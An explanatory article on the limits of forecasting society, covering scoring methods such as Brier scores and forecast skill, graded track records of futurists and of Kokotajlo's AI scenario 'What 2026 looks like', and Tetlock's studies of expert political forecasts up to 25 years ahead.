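# How far ahead social and cultural outcomes can be forecast

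## What counts as a forecast of society, and how is it scored?

Social forecasting is the attempt to state in advance how a society will change, including its population, incomes, government and beliefs. Demographers, central banks, intelligence agencies and political scientists all do it. A smaller group of researchers collects these predictions and later compares them with what happened. Most of what anyone knows about the limits of foresight comes from these comparisons. They need rules, because almost any prediction can look prescient or silly afterwards, depending on how loosely it is worded and what the reader compares it with.

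### Levels, events and paths

Suppose three people make forecasts about the same country. A demographer expects it to have 60 million people in 2050. A political analyst expects a revolution in 2031. A sociologist expects the share of adults who oppose the death penalty to rise from 45% to 60% over the next fifteen years.

A demographer who predicts a country's population on a given date is forecasting a level. The number will be wrong, if only by a few thousand people, so the useful measure is the size of the error. An analyst who predicts a revolution is forecasting an event, which either happens or doesn't. Naming a year is a poor way to forecast an event, because if the analyst says 2031 and the revolution comes in January 2032, the forecast counts as a failure even though the analyst may well have known something. Forecasters avoid this by giving a probability that the event will happen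 within some window, such as 30% by the end of 2035. A sociologist who predicts how a quantity will change over time is forecasting a path, which can end in the right place after being wrong in every year along the way.

Events need more careful wording than levels do. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a study of expert forecasts reaching up to 25 years ahead, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues counted a secession only if at least one other state recognised it. They counted a new nuclear power only if the country declared itself one and had set off a verifiable test explosion. They aim for questions that a clairvoyant could answer without asking what they mean. India was still hard to classify, because it had exploded a device in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear power. The scores did not change when the researchers rescored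 their five-year forecasts with India counted earlier, but "revolution" would be far harder to define.

All three forecasts above are simply about what will happen, whereas a conditional forecast is about what will happen if someone takes a given action or a given event occurs. Some official projections are closer to conditional forecasts than they look. In *The trouble with predictions* (Bundesbank, 2018), the economists Jörg Breitung and Malte Knüppel note that euro-area central bank staff base their three-year projections partly on assumed interest rates, so the later years are better read as scenarios than as forecasts.

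Whether a forecast is conditional affects how it is scored. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997. One gives North Korea a 90% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years if it survives, but only a 20% chance of surviving. The other gives it a 20% chance of becoming a nuclear power if it survives, and a 90% chance of surviving. Both therefore put the chance that it survives and becomes a nuclear power at 18%. North Korea did survive, and it tested a bomb in 2006, so both would get the same poor score on that combined forecast. On the conditional forecast, the first was nearly right and the second badly wrong. But a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so if North Korea had collapsed in 1999, neither conditional forecast could have been scored.

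### Baselines and horizons

The time between making a forecast and the date it is about is its lead time. Forecasts usually get worse as lead time grows, but "worse" needs a yardstick, since a miss of two million people could be a triumph or an embarrassment. The yardstick is a baseline, a simple rule that a forecast must beat. The usual rules are that nothing will change, that events will come as often as they did in the past, or that the trend will continue. Skill is the share of the baseline's error that a forecast removes:

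skill = 1 − (forecast error ÷ baseline error)

If a demographer's forecast misses by 2 million and a forecast of "no change" would have missed by 8 million, the demographer's skill is 75%. Measured against extending the trend, which would have missed by 2.5 million, the same forecast has a skill of 20%. A skill of zero means the forecast was no more accurate than the simple rule, and a negative skill means it was less accurate.

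Simple forecasting rules are surprisingly hard to beat. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) describes a 1984 comparison in which Schnaars forecast 98 annual series of consumer-product sales for five years ahead. Predicting no change in sales did as well as any of the five other extrapolation methods. A baseline can also be unfairly strong. One of the rules that Tetlock and colleagues compared with their experts used how often events actually occurred over the following 25 years, which no one could have known in 1988 or 1997.

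The forecast horizon is the longest lead time at which the best available forecasts of a quantity still beat a stated baseline. The idea developed in weather forecasting, and ecologists later borrowed it. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015) explain in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* that measuring a horizon requires first choosing a variable, a measure of forecast quality, and a threshold for good enough. The horizon depends on all three choices. *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, a study of 32-day weather forecasts, puts the limit at 16 to 23 days for conditions at one moment and one grid point, with the long-run climate record as the baseline. The limit is considerably longer for averages.

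How far ahead an economic outcome can be forecast can depend on how it is defined. Breitung and Knüppel took the average forecasts of professional economists for the G7 countries and the euro area, and asked at what lead time they stopped beating the plain average of the quantity. They stopped at about two quarters for GDP growth and about three for consumer price inflation. But the GDP figures were growth on the previous quarter, while the inflation figures were growth on the same quarter a year earlier. A year-on-year rate is roughly the sum of four quarterly ones, so a forecast of the first unknown quarter already includes three known quarters. With those known quarters removed, as in the Bundesbank brief, the inflation forecasts are informative only for the current quarter, a shorter reach than for GDP.

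The measured horizon also depends on how much data there is. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2021) sets out tests for finding the point past which forecasts are uninformative. With a couple of decades of quarterly figures, these tests could miss a small amount of real skill at longer lead times.

How far ahead a forecast is useful also depends on the precision its user needs. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of farming that requires weather forecasts to be right 80% of the time. If forecasts reach that standard only out to 10 days, a monthly forecast is no use to the farmer, even if it is still slightly more accurate than a guess from the climate record. For the same reason, nobody can state a single forecast horizon for "society". A country's population to within 10% and the name of its president are both facts about society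 in 2050, and there is no reason to expect them to be predictable equally far ahead.

### Scoring probabilities

The usual score for forecasts of events is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

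The squaring rewards honesty. If an event really has probability *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the expected score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. The same expression shows why "no change" does so well on rare events. Always answering zero gives an expected score of exactly *p*. For a 2% event that is 0.02, which looks superb beside the coin-tosser's 0.25, and a forecaster who knew the true probability and stated it would get 0.0196. The gap is almost nothing.

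Of the questions that Tetlock and colleagues asked about countries going nuclear, 2% came true within five years, so always answering "no" scored 0.02. Over 25 years 12% came true, and the same rule scored 0.12. A forecaster who averaged 0.06 on those 25-year questions would have a skill of 76% against the coin-tosser and 50% against always answering "no". The first figure would overstate the forecaster's ability, because always answering "no" already beats the coin-tosser.

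The Brier score also hardly penalizes a forecaster for giving a rare event no chance rather than a small one. If a catastrophe happens, someone who gave it 0% scores 1.00 and someone who gave it 2% scores 0.96. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is much harsher. The person who said 2% scores 3.9, and the person who said 0% scores infinity. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it where missing a cataclysm is the main worry. In their own data they had to soften it by treating each zero as 1%, because their answer scale went up in steps of ten points and 65% of answers were zero.

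Rare events also don't stay rare when the window is long. If an event has probability *f* in each period, independently of the other periods, the chance of escaping it *T* times running is (1 − f)^T. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^T

The standard example assumes, for illustration, a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. That makes 9.6% over ten years, 22% over 25 years and 63.4% over a century. Some people add up the yearly risks and get 100% for the century, while others mistakenly use the yearly figure of 1%. A forecast of "no change" is very likely to be right for a single year, but after 69 years the event is more likely than not to have happened. This calculation assumes that the risk is constant, so it will give the wrong answer if, for example, one secession makes the next more likely.

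### Calibration and resolution

A Brier score mixes two different abilities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to give higher probabilities to what happens than to what does not. The score splits up as follows:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty here is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and forecasters can't affect it. If three people each answer the same 100 questions, and the answer to 20 of them is yes, uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for all three.

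| Forecaster | Answers | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Ben | 60% on 20 questions (12 happen), 10% on the other 80 (8 happen) | 0 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Cleo | Sorts the questions as Ben does, but answers 90% and 0% | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.146 |

Ada is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts add nothing to the base rate. Cleo knows exactly as much as Ben but overstates it, and so loses more than half of her advantage over Ada. For long lead times, resolution matters most, because only resolution shows whether any foresight remains. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2050 can still be well calibrated about it by quoting a sound base rate.

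### Scoring numbers

Forecasts of levels and paths need a different measure because they are quantities, not probabilities. Percentage error becomes enormous or undefined when the true value is at or near zero, as stock returns and the monthly sales of slow-selling goods often are. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead. MASE divides the average size of the forecast's errors by the average size of the errors from predicting "no change" one step ahead, calculated over the earlier data used to fit the forecast.

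A MASE means little without the lead time, because it always divides the forecasts' average error by the typical change over a single step. If opposition to the death penalty has moved by 1.5 percentage points in a typical year, and a set of ten-year forecasts misses by 3 points on average, the MASE is 2. Those forecasts may still have beaten a forecast of "no change" over the same ten years. If "no change" would have missed by 9 points, they removed two thirds of its error.

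### The ceiling on any forecaster

A bad score can come from a bad forecaster or from a quantity that nobody could have forecast. Information theory offers a way to tell these apart, at least on paper. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, defines forecastability at lead time *h* as the information that present data carry about the outcome at *h*:

forecastability(h) = H(outcome at h) − H(outcome at h, given present data)

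*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty on which a fair coin toss counts as one bit. An event that happens half the time therefore starts with one bit of uncertainty. If an ideal forecaster can use today's data to split the cases evenly into those with a 90% chance and those with a 10% chance, 0.47 bits remain, so forecastability is 0.53 bits. If the same data support only 60% and 40% chances at a longer lead time, forecastability drops to 0.03 bits.

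Under the logarithmic score, that quantity is the largest average improvement any method can achieve over a baseline that uses only the long-run frequencies. The mathematics is standard, as Catt acknowledges, but this use of it is new. A better model can bring a forecaster closer to the ceiling, but only additional data can raise it. The error that remains at the ceiling is called irreducible error, because even the best possible model would make it with all the information available at the time.

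*How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, a Bank of Canada paper, notes that for a quantity that fluctuates around a stable average, forecasts beyond some lead time add nothing to that average. Forecasts need not become less informative smoothly as lead time increases. Catt gives the example of a monthly series with a strong yearly rhythm, where present data are informative about months 1 to 4 and months 11 to 13 but very little in between. Someone who stopped at the first failure, in month 5, would miss the later window. A new indicator that predicts months 6 to 8 would fill part of the gap. Petchey and colleagues call such gaps forecast blind-spots, and they are not visible when the horizon is given as a single number.

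For societies, the ceiling on forecastability is mostly a concept rather than a known value. Treating forecastability as a fixed function of lead time assumes that the process keeps the same statistical properties over the years, which may not be true of a society that industrialises or changes its constitution. Estimating it also requires long records, but a country has only one history and often only a few dozen annual figures for the quantity of interest. In practice, researchers learn how far ahead they can forecast by scoring old forecasts against what happened.

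## How well have futurists done?

Futurists predict in broad terms how people will work, travel, bring up children and govern themselves decades ahead. Many of the dates they wrote about have now passed, and a few people have scored the predictions. The share judged correct ranges from 3% to nearly half. Much of that spread comes from differences between the scorers, so the scores mean little unless you know the rules each scorer used.

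### The scores

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967, and the book made Kahn the leading futurist of his day. It listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each item from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met that standard, according to Muehlhauser (2017), who re-examined the exercise for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The experts gave some of their best ratings to business computing and satellite broadcasts straight to the home, and some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

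People who quote old futurists usually quote the ones who turned out right. To avoid this bias, Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were known for their stories. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked a small firm called Arb Research to grade their nonfiction. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' published nonfiction, and extracted every prediction it could find. Among predictions reaching at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got a little under half right. Heinlein got about 35% right according to Karnofsky's text, but 19 out of 60, or 32%, according to the accompanying table. Arb's own summary, in Leech (2022), *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, is that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

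Dan Luu, an engineer who once worked at Google, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and got far worse results. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was widely reported to be 86% accurate, based on 127 successes in 147 predictions. Luu checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited for this figure, and found 4 right out of 59. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the first part of his 1997 book *Visions*, from half a mark for a single prediction. Patrick Dixon, a business speaker, scored 8 out of 79 on the opening of *Futurewise* (1998). Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were mostly too vague to score.

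| Forecaster | Graded by | Predictions scored | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | Albright's panel | 100 | about 45% |
| Asimov | Arb | 52 | 44% |
| Clarke | Arb | 277 | 47% |
| Heinlein | Arb | 60 | 32% |
| Kurzweil | Luu | 59 | 7% |
| Kaku | Luu | about 17 | 3% |
| Dixon | Luu | 79 | 10% |

Karnofsky concludes that futurists' record looks "fine", or at least not hopeless. Luu thinks it is poor, and accuses Karnofsky of judging it too generously. Both have AI in mind. Karnofsky argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and his argument depends on long-range forecasts having some value. Luu doubts that the people making those forecasts have better methods than Kurzweil had.

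### How much depends on the marker

Of the futurists Luu grades, Karnofsky also covers only Kurzweil, and the two interpret the same data on him differently. Volunteers from the web forum LessWrong rated 105 of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Of all the votes, 12% were "true" and 52% were "false". Luu objects that volunteers could choose which predictions to skip, so these percentages partly reflect which predictions attracted votes. Averaging the votes on each prediction instead leaves only 3 of the 105 close enough to "true" to count.

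Luu is right about the totals, but averaging has its own bias. When raters disagree, the average moves toward the middle of the scale, which reduces the number of clear failures as well as clear successes. Only 32 of the 105 averages (30%, not 52%) are close to "false". Among the clear verdicts, 19% are true if one counts votes and 9% if one averages them, and it's hard to call either result fine.

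Luu grades strictly. A near miss counts as a miss, and a prediction joined by "and" fails if any part of it fails. Kurzweil expected that by 2009 people would be using computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepts the part about books but marks the whole prediction wrong. Dixon expected thousands of amateur disc jockeys, activists and eccentrics to broadcast over the internet from their bedrooms, perhaps with a camera. Most readers would probably call this one of the best cultural predictions in the book, but Luu marks it wrong because Dixon badly underestimated how many people would do it.

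Luu also left out some predictions for being too easy, such as Dixon's claim that the big television channels would lose viewers, which was already happening. Leaving out easy predictions is defensible, but it removes likely successes and so lowers the score. Luu also did it unevenly, since Dixon got credit for predicting the rise of online share dealing, another trend already under way. Readers commented on Luu's post and one caught an error, but Arb went further and offered to pay for every correction it accepted.

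Arb, by contrast, was too lenient. Among the entries marked "unambiguously right", Luu found claims that something "may well" happen and a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. Karnofsky's percentages also leave out everything Arb called ambiguous or a near miss. If all of those count as failures, Asimov drops to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Luu accepts that these scores are still several times those of the futurists Luu assessed. So the treatment of near misses explains only part of the disagreement. The science-fiction writers may also have made better predictions, or easier ones.

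The grade for one of Heinlein's 1949 predictions depends on what "we" means: "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later, so on a plain reading Heinlein was right, but Arb marked him wrong. When a reader objected in the comments under Karnofsky's essay, the person who had collected the data explained that the line comes from a scene about a couple who might retire to the Moon, where an elderly aunt already lives. In that setting "we" means ordinary people, who were not retiring to the Moon by 1999. The reader then found a copy of the book and agreed that the context pointed that way, but noted that Heinlein could still have insisted on his literal words.

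The prediction seems wrong to anyone who has read the whole scene, but nobody who saw only the sentence would grade it "wrong". The data collector agreed that most of the set falls far short of modern forecasting questions. In the same exchange, Arb changed its grade for another Heinlein prediction, about an electronic "brain" controlling all aircraft, from "right" to "ambiguous".

### No odds and no yardstick

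Even with better grading, the evidence would have two gaps. Old futurists rarely said how sure they were, and nobody recorded how hard their predictions looked at the time.

Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each of their 100 innovations, and that they would agree in about 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true, and cites as support their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They called those even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means chances between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have thought the items on the main list were more than 83% likely.

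If the forecasters gave each of the 100 items a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score is 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item a 50% chance. Karnofsky replies that being overconfident is different from having nothing interesting to say, and that getting 40–50% of bold predictions right is not a bad record. The distinction is fair, but it supports the forecasters only if their predictions were bold. We can't tell whether they were, because nobody polled other experts on the same 100 items in 1967.

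Arb tried to fill this gap by rating the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). On predictions rated 4 or 5, Heinlein got 1 right out of 17. Asimov got 10 out of 21 and Clarke 14 out of 24, slightly better than they did overall. Perhaps they were better at hard predictions, but it is at least as likely that people looking back from 2022 can't tell which predictions were hard in 1964. Luu points out that Kurzweil's successes were mostly dull ones, such as the absence of a global economic collapse and the continued spread of cochlear implants. These did not depend on his theory of accelerating progress.

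Open Philanthropy also commissioned a researcher named Mullins to collect and grade long-range forecasts from old documents. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the results hard to learn from. Some forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 said that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, which could be true or false depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Others are precise but hard to check, because the relevant statistics are missing or contradict each other. Mullins compared the forecasts with an estimate of how well random guesses would have done, but Muehlhauser did not find the estimate convincing.

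Even when forecasts are precise and checkable, grading them only as right or wrong ignores how close they came. A futurist whose forecasts were all close could still have a hit rate of zero. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level was about 370, so the forecast was wrong. But the level in 1972 was about 327, so a forecast of "no change" would have missed by about 43 parts per million instead of 10. The 1972 forecast's error was 77% smaller than that, which gives it a skill of 77%.

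Futurists' records can also look better than they are because successful predictions are more likely to be remembered. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to put on a website, and Luu says almost no one checks the other 480. Karnofsky tried to avoid this bias in choosing authors, but one commenter doubted that it had worked. Science fiction that comes to look ridiculous tends to go out of print, so the writers still famous in 2022 may be the ones whose picture of the future held up. Luu's study has a similar problem, because its better forecasters, such as the programmer Steve Yegge (about half right on nine predictions from 2004), came from Luu's memory of people who had done well.

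### Technology against society

Hardly any of these sets can show whether futurists foresee society as well as they foresee machines. Kahn and Wiener's 100 items are all technical. Luu graded plenty of social predictions but did not count them separately. Arb dropped every prediction that had no bearing on technology, which removes most of politics. It did, however, separate predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture. Subtracting one from the other in Karnofsky's tables gives this comparison, with ambiguous cases left out:

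| Author | What technology could do | Its effects on economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three futurists did worse on effects than on technical predictions. If ambiguous cases count as failures, the gap narrows to 42% for technical predictions against 31% for effects. The sample has very few technical predictions from Asimov, and most of the total are Clarke's. The two kinds of prediction may also differ in difficulty.

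Dixon's failures suggest one reason for the gap. He foresaw that phone lines would get cheaper, and concluded that households would install lots of them. He foresaw a great deal of commerce on the internet, and concluded that untraceable transactions would end income tax by 2020. In each case he was roughly right about the technology but wrong about what people and governments would do with it, and a forecast of a social effect has to get both right. The physicist Gerard O'Neill saw a similar problem in earlier futurists, who he thought had expected too much social and political change and too little from technology. He tried to correct for this in his own forecasts, but expected too much from technology when he predicted many space colonies by about 2010.

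A 1998 survey shows that the pattern is not universal. Gallup and *USA Today* asked 1,055 Americans what life would be like in 2025, and Evans and Saad compared the answers with what happened in *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results*. The public did reasonably well on politics. 69% correctly expected a Black president, though 66% wrongly expected a woman president. Most also expected gay marriage to be legal and common, according to KSL's *Americans in 1998 tried to predict 2025. Here's what they got right* (2025), a reprint of a CNN article. The public did badly on medicine. 61% thought people would routinely live to 100, 60% expected a cure for AIDS and 59% a cure for cancer, although 76% correctly expected a deadly new disease. A majority also expected crime to increase, but it fell.

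Too few of the questions can be scored to show whether Americans in 1998 had any foresight about 2025. Twelve have published percentages and fairly clear answers, including the ones on space travel for ordinary people (29% expected it), a nuclear strike (48%) and contact with aliens (26%). Treating the share of people who expected an event as a probability gives the public a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), worse than the 0.17 for always answering "no". Adding the question on gay marriage reverses the result, because always answering "no" then scores 0.23 and the public scores at most 0.22.

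### A scenario for 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about AI. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and so on. Reviewers have admired it. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "he got it all right," though he then listed several errors.

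Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims from the story's first three years, with 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share completely right falls from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Some decline is natural because each year of the story builds on the last. The grading took about an hour and rested mostly on intuition, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Spicer had the impression that the technical claims did better than the social ones, but did not count them separately.

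Kokotajlo foresaw that programs that predict text would become chatbots, that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves before answering, and that they would then become agents that could carry out tasks. He also got the timing about right. But he expected a flood of AI propaganda, AI-driven censorship, and an internet split into separate systems for different political camps. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, discussed these last three forecasts with him, and he conceded that the propaganda forecast was basically a miss and that he was "probably just wrong" about the other two.

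He explained that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to lean left and to moderate what people posted accordingly. He assumed that they would keep doing so with better tools, and that conservatives would leave and build their own systems. Instead, such moderation went out of fashion, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some of the companies moved towards Donald Trump. He had extrapolated the political trend as he had the technical ones, but it reversed.

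Nardo (2026) concludes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who forecast AI well did so by extrapolating straight-line trends, and that politics and culture offer no such trends. Nardo finds the same pattern in *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and others. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but in the scenario China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and in reality they still compete with each other.

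The contrast is real but less tidy than Nardo's lists of successes and failures suggest. The four political and cultural failures are all part of one story about AI and persuasion, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Nardo's "mostly technical" successes include the prediction that chatbots would talk about their feelings while companies shaped what they said, which is at least half cultural. Kokotajlo also made an ordinary technical mistake by expecting new chip factories much too soon. Nobody can yet measure how much AI propaganda there has been, and Kokotajlo told Collier that its effect might be as large as he had predicted or close to nothing.

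### "It was never a prediction"

Kokotajlo says that his story was not a prediction in the sense of being something he was confident of in every part. He argues that writing out a future in detail shows whether it is consistent and raises questions that nobody would otherwise have asked. Futurists have long made similar disclaimers. Toffler told his readers that no serious futurist deals in predictions, and asked them to imagine "probably" in front of every "will". Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by saying that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He later changed the dates to "1970s and 1980s", and later still denied that he and his wife had ever made predictions.

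The defence is sound for a scenario as a whole. If a scenario makes 35 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 1 in 2,500, so it is unfair to mark the whole scenario wrong because part of it failed. But about 28 of the 35 claims should be right, and that can be checked. Toffler's claims can be checked too, even though he qualified them with "probably", because things that are probably true should turn out true more often than not.

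Whether a described future counts as a forecast depends on why the writer chose it. Someone exploring possibilities might describe several very different futures without claiming that any is the most likely. Kokotajlo's post is a forecast because he tried to write the most realistic future he could, and a copy on another forum is labelled "Daniel's median future". He has also treated it as a forecast by publicly reviewing what he got wrong. Ehrlich's defence fails because he gave a date for the famine in his book and wrote that nothing could prevent it.

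The reply works better for *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo's team published in 2026. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo presents it as a proposal for how the United States and China could agree to slow AI down. It is a conditional forecast of what might follow if governments took a particular course, so no one can grade it unless they take that course.

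## How far ahead do political experts beat simple rules?

Futurists rarely gave odds, and hardly anyone compared their predictions with a simple rule. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who commented on politics for a living to put probabilities on future events. Once the outcomes were known, he compared the accuracy of their forecasts with that of simple rules that require no political knowledge. The results are some of the best evidence on how far ahead political expertise helps, but people have been misreporting them for twenty years, and Tetlock has sometimes contributed to the errors.

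### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock published the main results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He had recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years' experience, according to Collins's summary, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. The main questions looked one to five years ahead and offered three possible outcomes. For example, an expert might rate how likely a country's growth was to be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, count 82,361 forecasts, while Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives about 28,000 predictions. The counts probably differ because each question called for three ratings.

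The experts did slightly better than a rule that gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, which later headlines called a "dart-throwing chimpanzee". They did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. But they were hardly more accurate in their own field than outside it, and on average they did slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat them by a wide margin.

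In a 2017 Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock called overconfidence the major finding. Events that experts were 90% sure of happened only about 70% of the time. Overconfidence can make a well-informed person score worse than an ignorant one. Suppose an analyst gives one of three outcomes a 90% chance and the other two 5% each, and the favoured outcome happens 60% of the time. The analyst's favourite is right nearly twice as often as a blind guess would be. But if forecasts are scored by adding up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the actual result, where lower is better, the analyst averages 0.695 and equal odds score 0.667. Tschoegl and Armstrong's report that forecasters often did worse than equal odds therefore doesn't show that the forecasters knew nothing.

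Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily made better forecasts than those who explained everything through one big idea. He called the first group "foxes" and the second "hedgehogs". When an outcome surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' forecasts explained 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%. Hedgehogs did worse inside their own field than outside it. But their errors partly cancelled out because they believed in different big ideas, and the average of all their forecasts was more accurate than those of 95% of individual hedgehogs.

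Many people take Tetlock's findings to mean that experts are no better than chimps and that forecasting more than five years ahead is hopeless. During the Brexit campaign, the British politician Michael Gove cited Tetlock's book as a reason to doubt experts who opposed leaving the EU. Tetlock had encouraged this reading. He co-wrote an article for *Foreign Policy*, quoted in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard, often impossible*, which said that at five years most experts do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps".

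Tetlock's book showed that experts had trouble beating simple rules when forecasting changes in leadership, policy and economic indicators. In a later paper on 25-year forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues point out that the book did not show, as is popularly believed, that experts were no better than chance or that forecasts beyond five years were futile. Accuracy did fall with lead time, at a rate that varied by region, period and subject, but the book had no data that bore directly on forecasts beyond five years.

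The design also helped the dart-thrower. According to Collins, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that the questions were hard and had few possible answers, so experts couldn't gain points for knowing that an economy wouldn't grow by a million per cent. The objection is fair, but it doesn't excuse the experts' performance against the extrapolation rule, which was tested on the same questions.

### A year ahead, and the claim about ten

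From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a much larger tournament. Five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and its most accurate members became known as superforecasters. The tournament showed that some people forecast politics much better than others, and that organisers can find and train them.

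The Good Judgment Project showed little about long lead times, because its questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%, which left out most of the near-certainties that make a forecast of "no change" so hard to beat.

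In *Superforecasting* (2015), their book about the project, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and occasional lucky guesses. This was a reasonable summary of the evidence published at the time, but Tetlock already had a set of unscored forecasts that extended much further ahead.

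### The 25-year forecasts

Tetlock had collected these forecasts as a sideline to *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Each round covered 21 countries. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Most people finished the nuclear questions in about an hour. Fifteen of the 47 participants counted as experts on nuclear weapons, and 9 of the 34 in the 1997 group counted as experts on borders.

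The last 25-year questions came due in 2022. The table below gives the Brier scores (lower is better). The "base rate" column shows the score for giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. The last column shows the experts' skill relative to that rule.

| Subject and lead time | Share that happened | Base rate | No change | Non-experts | Experts | Experts' skill |
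|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | .02 | .02 | .03 | .02 | about 0% |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | .09 | .10 | .06 | .03 | 67% |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | .10 | .12 | .08 | .05 | 50% |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | .09 | .10 | .06 | .06 | 33% |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | .11 | .13 | .07 | .07 | 36% |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | .17 | .23 | .15 | .15 | 12% |

On borders, experts and non-experts did equally well, and their skill fell from about a third at five and ten years to about 12% at 25 years. On nuclear weapons, experts still had about 50% skill at 25 years, compared with 20% for non-experts and 30% for the two groups combined.

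These percentages are approximate because the published scores have only two decimal places. The 12% could be anything from 6% to 17%, and the 50% anything from 42% to 57%. The zero for five-year nuclear forecasts means very little because only one event, Pakistan's 1998 test (from the 1997 list), happened in that window.

Forecasters could not have known the base rates in advance, but they could have predicted "no change". Measured against that rule, the border forecasts had 40% skill at 5 years, 46% at 10 and 35% at 25. The forecasters were therefore still well ahead of the simplest available rule at 25 years. They could still tell that some borders would change, but had mostly lost the ability to say which ones.

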